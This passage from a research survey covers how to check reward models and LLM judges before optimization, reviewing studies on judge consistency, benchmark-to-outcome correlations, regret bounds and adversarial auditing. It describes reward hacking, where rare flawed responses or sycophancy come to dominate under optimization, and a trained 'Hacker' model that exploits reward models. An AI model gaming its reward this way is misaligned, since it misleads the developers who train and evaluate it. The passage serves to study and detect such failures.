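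Together, the studies support treating inconsistency on clearly different responses as a warning about a judge. They give less support to choosing one judge over another because its overall inconsistency rate is slightly lower. Ranking 200 texts also differs from training a system, where most of the responses compared are close in quality. A judge that decided every close call in favor of the longer response would repeatedly reward length, yet pass both of Feng and colleagues' tests on those pairs.

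Judges can also be consistent within one run but not between runs, or the reverse. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two. A judge that picked a random ranking for each run and answered accordingly would never produce a cycle, but its rankings would change completely from run to run, while one that gave the same circular answers every time would be stable but contradict itself within each run. The researchers had language models decide which homeless households or emergency patients should get priority. A Llama model always had the fewest cycles, but a Qwen model gave the most stable rankings across runs, so a developer who tested for only one kind of consistency would have chosen a different judge depending on which kind it was.

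Judges may be inconsistent partly because they change their criteria from one pair to the next. Feng and colleagues had a judge write a rubric once for each question and apply it to every pair of answers. This led to 16% fewer verdicts that changed with the order of the answers and 11% fewer contradictions. The result resembles how people construct preferences, since fixing the criteria in advance leaves less to construct each time.

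### Axiom tests on language models

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) also tests whether language models' own choices satisfy the axioms of utility theory. Twelve models had to choose between investments described by their expected return and risk, without writing out any reasoning. All of them avoided investments with both lower return and higher risk. Their choices were also mostly transitive, with scores between 0.86 and 1.00, where 1 is perfect.

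The models did much worse on independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding a third option not change the odds between the first two. Suppose a model picks investment A 75% of the time and B 25% of the time, for odds of 3 to 1. When a clearly worse investment C is added, the model picks A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. A is still the favorite, but its odds against B have fallen to 2 to 1. Scores on this test ranged from 0.12 to 0.92. When the two investments were identical, most models also strongly favored one position in the list. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not, so the instability affects choices mainly when two options are nearly equal.

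Models may answer more consistently if they write out their reasoning first. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested whether models satisfied completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, and found that they did so more often when they reasoned first. Prompts that told a model to feel an emotion made it slightly less consistent. But training a model to reason does not always make it a more consistent judge. Wang and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 gave scores that conflicted with its comparisons 59% of the time, about twice the rate of the ordinary version. They suspect that training on mathematics had damaged its ability to judge.

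These results are relevant to generative judges that receive the options together. A scalar reward model scores each response separately, so adding a third response can't change the gap between the other two, and the preferences implied by its scores can't form a cycle. The evidence is indirect even for judges, because choosing an investment differs from assessing someone else's answer. A tester could show a judge two good responses, add a third that is plainly worse than both, and check whether the judge's preference between the first two changes. For judges that rank several responses at once, this test is a proposal based on analogy with the investment experiment.

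## Whether the checks predict what optimization will do

A developer runs these checks before optimization, so a check is useful only if the reward models that do well on it produce better systems. To test this, researchers have to measure several reward models, optimize against each one and compare the resulting systems. They have done this mainly for accuracy on held-out comparisons.

### Similar accuracy, different results

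In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same data after flipping a different share of the labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as flawed versions of it, which gave 90 pairs. They also optimized an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against each reward model. For each pair, they calculated the gain in true reward from optimizing against the flawed model as a share of the gain from optimizing against the true one. If those gains are 1.2 and 2, for example, the share is 60%.

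Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this share for best-of-n selection and 0.61 for PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results. With one choice of true reward, the true score hardly fell as selection became stronger, while with another it fell noticeably for almost every flawed model. The 90 pairs all come from ten models, so they provide much less evidence than 90 independent cases would. The models also differed only in how many labels were flipped at random, whereas real raters tend to share biases.

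Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, judged the optimized systems by their results on ordinary tasks. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, and for most of them the reward model has to pick the one right answer out of four. They used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 responses on seven sets of tasks, including mathematics and coding. The correlation between benchmark score and task results was 0.87.

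The results were different with reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used PPO with 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training. They called a reward model "matched" if it was built from the Tulu family and trained on prompts like those used in PPO.

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Result with best-of-16 | Result after PPO |
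|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Matched, but deliberately trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built from a different model | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Trained on different prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The two result columns cover different tasks, so only figures within a column are comparable. The benchmark could identify bad reward models but could not rank the good ones. Among the nine good matched models, benchmark scores differed by almost 19 points but results after PPO by only 1.2, and the best result came from the model with the second-lowest benchmark score.

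The three reward models built from a different model than Tulu, the system being trained, had the highest benchmark scores and the best results in best-of-16 selection, but PPO with them barely improved Tulu. The mismatch was not large, since Tulu and the Llama model used to build them share the same base model. Malik and colleagues found the same gap with a weaker KL penalty, and other benchmarks also overrated the mismatched models. They advise developers to copy the training recipe of a top-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself. Their experiment doesn't establish why the mismatch matters, and it includes only five mismatched models.

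Malik and colleagues also report the best checkpoint from each run. A system that improved and then collapsed would look as good as one that kept its gains, so the narrow range of results for matched models could hide differences in overoptimization.

Accuracy may fail to predict training results partly because it ignores the size of the gaps between scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that, for almost any two levels of accuracy, the more accurate reward model can improve a system much more slowly if its scores for the system's own responses vary too little. Suppose three responses, from worst to best, get scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. The order is perfect, but the gaps are so small that reinforcement learning pushes the system only weakly towards the best response. Scores of 0.1, 0 and 1 put the first two in the wrong order but push the system strongly towards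 the third. A tester can measure how much the scores vary before training begins.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two generative judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy was nearly identical on three benchmarks. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, the judges scored 74.1% and 74.7%. The researchers then used each judge to supervise PPO training of the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The reward rose in both runs, but on outside tests the model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

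The judges differed in the reasons they gave. In one of the paper's examples, a user says that a presentation went terribly. A judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply to the clinical one, but gives the reply's bullet points as the reason. A system trained with this judge could learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro compare the judges' explanations with reference explanations. On HelpSteer3, the reasons did not match for 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

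They then defined a fidelity score, the share of all comparisons in which both the verdict and the reason are right. They correlated it with the trained systems' average results on eight benchmarks:

| Test set | Correlation of accuracy with results | Correlation of fidelity with results |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.366 | 0.947 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.382 | 0.924 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.220 | 0.963 |

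The contrast is striking, but it seems to rest on only seven judges. With so few, a measured correlation of 0.366 is compatible with a true value from about −0.5 to 0.9. The result also depends heavily on RRM-32B, the one judge whose system collapsed. Without it, the HelpSteer3 correlations are about 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for fidelity, so most of fidelity's advantage comes from identifying that judge. A developer would want a check to identify such a judge, but fidelity did so in only one case.

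The fidelity score also depends heavily on Gemini. For two of the three test sets, Gemini wrote the reference explanations after being told which response had won, so it may have invented plausible reasons that the raters never had. People checked Gemini's comparisons of explanations in 53 cases and largely agreed with them.

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, found much weaker correlations. Their benchmark tests whether a reward model scores a response that suits a particular user above a well-written one that ignores what the user wants. They used six scalar reward models to optimize a half-billion-parameter Qwen model, both by best-of-16 selection and by PPO without a KL penalty. The rank correlation between benchmark scores and optimization results was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO.

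These figures are higher than those of two earlier personalized benchmarks, which reached 0.03 and 0.14 for PPO. But with six models, a random ranking would reach 0.37 about a quarter of the time. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score came second under both methods, and PPO with two of the six left the system worse than before. Ma and colleagues report narrow margins of error for each reward model's accuracy, but these reflect the benchmark's thousands of pairs and don't reduce the uncertainty from having only six reward models.

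### When low error still allows a bad result

A reward model can be accurate on average and still lead to a bad system if its rare errors are large and optimization can reach them. Wen and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Fluri and others on this problem, subtitled "Low training error does not guarantee low regret". Regret is the true reward lost by optimizing the wrong reward instead of the right one.

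Suppose ordinary responses deserve a score of 5 and get it. One response in 10,000 is of a bad type that deserves 0 but gets 10. The average error is only 10/10,000, or 0.001, and a test on 300 random responses would miss the bad type 97% of the time. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight λ multiplies the odds of the bad type by e^(5/λ), because it scores 5 more than an ordinary response:

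| λ | Share of bad responses after training | Average score | True average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 8.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.25 | over 99.9% | 10.0 | 0.0 |

The bad type takes over roughly when its score advantage divided by λ exceeds the logarithm of its rarity, here ln 10,000, or about 9.2. A strong enough penalty keeps it rare but also holds back real improvements that start out equally rare.

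A general bound relates the error before optimization to the error afterwards:

error in the trained system's average reward ≤ √(C × ε)

Here ε is the mean squared error on the data used to test the reward model. The coverage coefficient C measures how far the trained system has moved from those data. To calculate it, we divide each response's probability under the trained system by its probability in the data, then average these ratios over the responses the system writes. In the example, ε is 10²/10,000 = 0.01. If the trained system writes only the bad type, each response it writes is 10,000 times as likely as in the data, so C is 10,000. The bound is then √(10,000 × 0.01) = 10, which is exactly how much the reward model overrates that system.

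*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) describes such a coefficient as an "amplification factor" for the reward model's error. Better algorithms cannot remove the problem in the worst case. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves that, for every learning method, there is some true reward for which regret is at least on the order of √(C × ε). *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves a similar limit for methods that choose among a system's responses, including best-of-n.

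These are worst-case results, so they do not imply that a typical reward model has such errors, but they show why a single accuracy figure cannot rule such errors out. Low test error supports a prediction about the trained system only if the system's responses remain common enough in the test data.

### How many random probes would be enough

The same difficulty affects every decision-analysis check that a tester runs on randomly chosen responses. Suppose a reward model passes all 300 random probes. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The tester can therefore be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, but it could still be just under 1%.

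With a failure rate of 0.5%, the reward model would pass all 300 probes 22% of the time. But 1,000 samples would include at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99%. If failures score higher than sound responses, best-of-n selection over those samples would return a failure almost every time.

A tester would need about 58,000 random probes without a failure to be 95% confident that a search over 1,000 samples would encounter a failure at most 5% of the time. This may be feasible when a program can run the whole check, for instance by rewording a response and comparing the two scores. It is much too expensive if people have to answer a trade-off question for each probe.

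The calculation assumes that failures are spread evenly over prompts. If half the responses to 1% of prompts are failures and all other responses are sound, the overall rate is again 0.5%, but a search would find failures on only that 1% of prompts. Random probes should therefore sample many prompts rather than many responses to a few prompts.

### Aiming the probes

A tester can find failures with far fewer probes by testing the kinds of responses the optimizer will produce. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) applies this idea to collecting new labels. The reward model's error shrinks as labels accumulate, but the coverage coefficient can be arbitrarily large, so the paper's method chooses which responses to label to keep that coefficient small. The responses have to cover what a system might write under the current reward, under the true reward, and in between.

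A simpler approach is to examine only the responses that best-of-n selection picks, with n rising from 1 to the largest search the developer can afford. With a failure rate of 0.5%, and assuming that failures outscore every sound response, 20 prompts give these chances:

| Responses per prompt | Chance that the top response is a failure | Chance of at least one failure in 20 top responses |
|---|---|---|
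| 1 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10 | 5% | 63% |
| 100 | 39% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 99% | over 99.9% |

With 100 responses per prompt, a tester who reads only 20 responses will almost certainly see the problem. The tester can also see how far optimization can go before failures become common. Failures that get low scores would rarely appear in such a sample, but an optimizer would rarely select them either.

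Wen and colleagues provide some evidence for testing reward models on high-quality responses. In their experiment, accuracy predicted the results of PPO best when the test pairs contrasted a top-ranked response with a middling one. For best-of-n, which optimized less aggressively, accuracy predicted the results best when the pairs contrasted a middling response with a poor one. Drawing the test responses from the system they later optimized did not consistently improve the predictions, so the quality of the responses seems to matter more than which system wrote them.

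Best-of-n can only find failures that the starting system sometimes produces. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) search more actively by training a language model, the "Hacker", to get high scores from a fixed reward model. At the same time, they train a classifier, the "Auditor", to recognize the Hacker's exploits from the reward model's internal activity. When they later train the real system, they reduce the reward for responses that the Auditor rates as suspicious.

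With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, ordinary PPO raised the rate of sycophantic answers from 34% to 68%, while PPO with the Auditor left it at 36%. To test the search alone, Beigi and colleagues retrained the reward model on the Hacker's responses and then ran PPO without the Auditor. The rate was then 43%, compared with 48% for a method that searches for responses on which reward models disagree. They argue that the second method did worse because reward models trained on the same data, like refits of a single model, can share biases and so agree about them.

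A developer can use the Hacker as a trial run before optimization. It can produce high-scoring responses for people to read while there is still time to fix the reward model. If it finds nothing, a longer search or a more capable system might still find a flaw. Beigi and colleagues measured only sycophancy, length and cheating on coding tests, so their results do not show how well the method finds unexpected kinds of failure.

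### Few but decisive questions

Instead of sampling, a tester can work out which questions would separate good rewards from bad ones. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) compares this to a driving test, which uses a few well-chosen situations to judge how someone will drive in general. The method assumes that the person's reward and the tested agent's reward are both weighted sums of the same known features.

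Under this assumption, each correct choice between two options rules out some combinations of weights. If the features of the better option minus those of the worse one are Δ, the agent's weights w must satisfy:

w · Δ > 0

The tester lists the choices that an acceptable agent must get right and removes any that follow from the others. In one of the paper's examples, an agent on a grid gains 50 for reaching the goal, loses 1 for each ordinary square and loses 50 for each square of water. Two questions are enough here, one on whether the agent prefers reaching the goal to wandering over more ordinary squares, and one on whether it prefers ordinary squares to water. Any agent that maximizes a weighted sum of these three features and answers both questions correctly will take an optimal route.

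Brown and colleagues also tested the method on simulated driving, where the tester learns the person's weights from their choices. With a simulated person, one test of six questions, selected from 100 answered comparisons, correctly classified every reward it was given. In a pilot study, a test built from human answers was 72% accurate.

A similar test for a reward model could use trade-off probes. Suppose people accept exchange rates between 200 and 400 extra words for one more correct fact. If the reward is a weighted sum of facts and words, with a penalty for each word, two comparisons are enough to check whether its rate is acceptable. Adding one correct fact and 200 words to an answer should raise the reward, while adding one correct fact and 400 words should lower it.

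Two questions are no longer enough if the penalty for length changes at 1,000 words, or if the model also rewards flattery. Brown and colleagues point out that the features can be complicated and a neural network can learn them. A scalar reward model's final layer computes a weighted sum of learned features, but nobody knows whether any weights on those features would match people's preferences. A decisive test of a language reward model can therefore confirm an exchange rate near the answers used in the test, but it can't validate the whole model. The proposal to apply the method to language reward models rests on analogy.

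### Training on the checks

If developers train reward models to pass a check, they may get models that pass it without being any better. Lai and colleagues provide a useful test of this concern, because they trained judges on verdicts alone and on verdicts and reasons together. These are the judges' scores on RewardBench 2 pairs and the average results of the systems they trained:

| Judge | Accuracy | Fidelity | System's average result |
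|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, before training | 82.7% | 62.4% | 58.1 |
| Trained on verdicts | 89.2% | 66.1% | 57.6 |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 89.8% | 70.3% | 59.7 |
| 14 billion parameters, before training | 87.9% | 70.2% | 59.1 |
| Trained on verdicts | 88.1% | 62.5% | 59.4 |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 92.0% | 78.5% | 61.7 |

Accuracy was a poor guide to improvement once it became the training target. Training the smaller judge on verdicts raised its accuracy by 6.5 points, but the system it supervised did slightly worse. For the larger judge, the same training barely changed accuracy and lowered fidelity by almost 8 points.

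Fidelity remained useful as a target. Both judges trained on reasons had higher fidelity and produced better systems. Lai and colleagues graded reasons with one language model during training and another in the final test, which makes the test more independent, but not fully, because Gemini wrote reference explanations for both. The system's results on outside benchmarks are better evidence that the judges really improved.

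RewardBench also gives grounds for concern. Malik and colleagues found that leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower on the second version than on the first. The second version is harder, which accounts for some of the drop. But the two scores agreed less closely for other developers' models than for models that Malik and colleagues had trained. They take this as a possible sign that the other developers had tuned their models to the first version.

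The usual reply is that developers can hold out some checks. Malik and colleagues took most of their prompts from unreleased human conversations and made sure that none overlapped with twenty common benchmarks. Wu and colleagues found that training on paraphrases also helped with some kinds of edits that were not in the training data. This suggests that training on one check can improve results on a held-out one.

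Testing a reward model on new examples of a check it was trained on gives weaker evidence than testing it on a different kind of check. A reward model trained on dominance checks with inserted factual errors could learn to recognize those errors and still miss natural ones. Malik and colleagues found that reward models had more trouble with natural errors than with errors a language model was told to make. A developer who trains on inserted errors should therefore hold out natural errors for testing, and perhaps a set of gamble questions.

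Held-back checks also become less reliable if developers use them repeatedly to choose between models. Suppose 100 reward models each have a true pass rate of 80%, and a developer tests them all on the same 300 items. Chance alone typically shifts each score by about 2.3 points, and if these shifts are independent, the best of the 100 will score about 86%. The developer needs another set of items to find out that this model is no better than the others.

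### Checks without evidence from optimization

Most of the checks from decision analysis have no evidence of this kind. As far as published work shows, nobody has measured any of the following on a set of reward models and compared the scores with what happened after optimization:

- whether the model's interactions between attributes match people's trade-offs at different levels of a third attribute
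- whether raters accept the model's exchange rates
- whether its indifference probabilities match people's answers about gambles
- whether it respects dominance and unanimous preferences
- whether its rankings hold when the same raters label the data again
- whether fitting it to choices and to matching answers gives the same ranking

The rewording check comes closest to having evidence that it predicts the effects of optimization, because Wu and colleagues tried their less wording-sensitive reward model in best-of-n selection. But they compared only a few trained models and did not test whether sensitivity to wording predicts results across many models. Researchers have compared the consistency of generative judges with their accuracy and with human rankings, but not with the behavior of systems trained using those judges. Changing how attribute scores are combined, or training on willingness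 to pay, has altered the resulting systems, but these results don't show whether testing the reward's form or scale would have predicted the difference.

Researchers could compare the checks directly with optimization results, but this would take a lot of computation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, they would need about 29 reward models, more than any of the PPO studies used. Each of Malik and colleagues' PPO runs took two days on 16 GPUs, so 29 runs would take about 22,000 GPU-hours. Best-of-n selection would take much less computation because every reward model can score the same stored responses. But the mismatched reward models did well in best-of-16 selection and badly in PPO, so researchers would still have to repeat the comparison with reinforcement learning.
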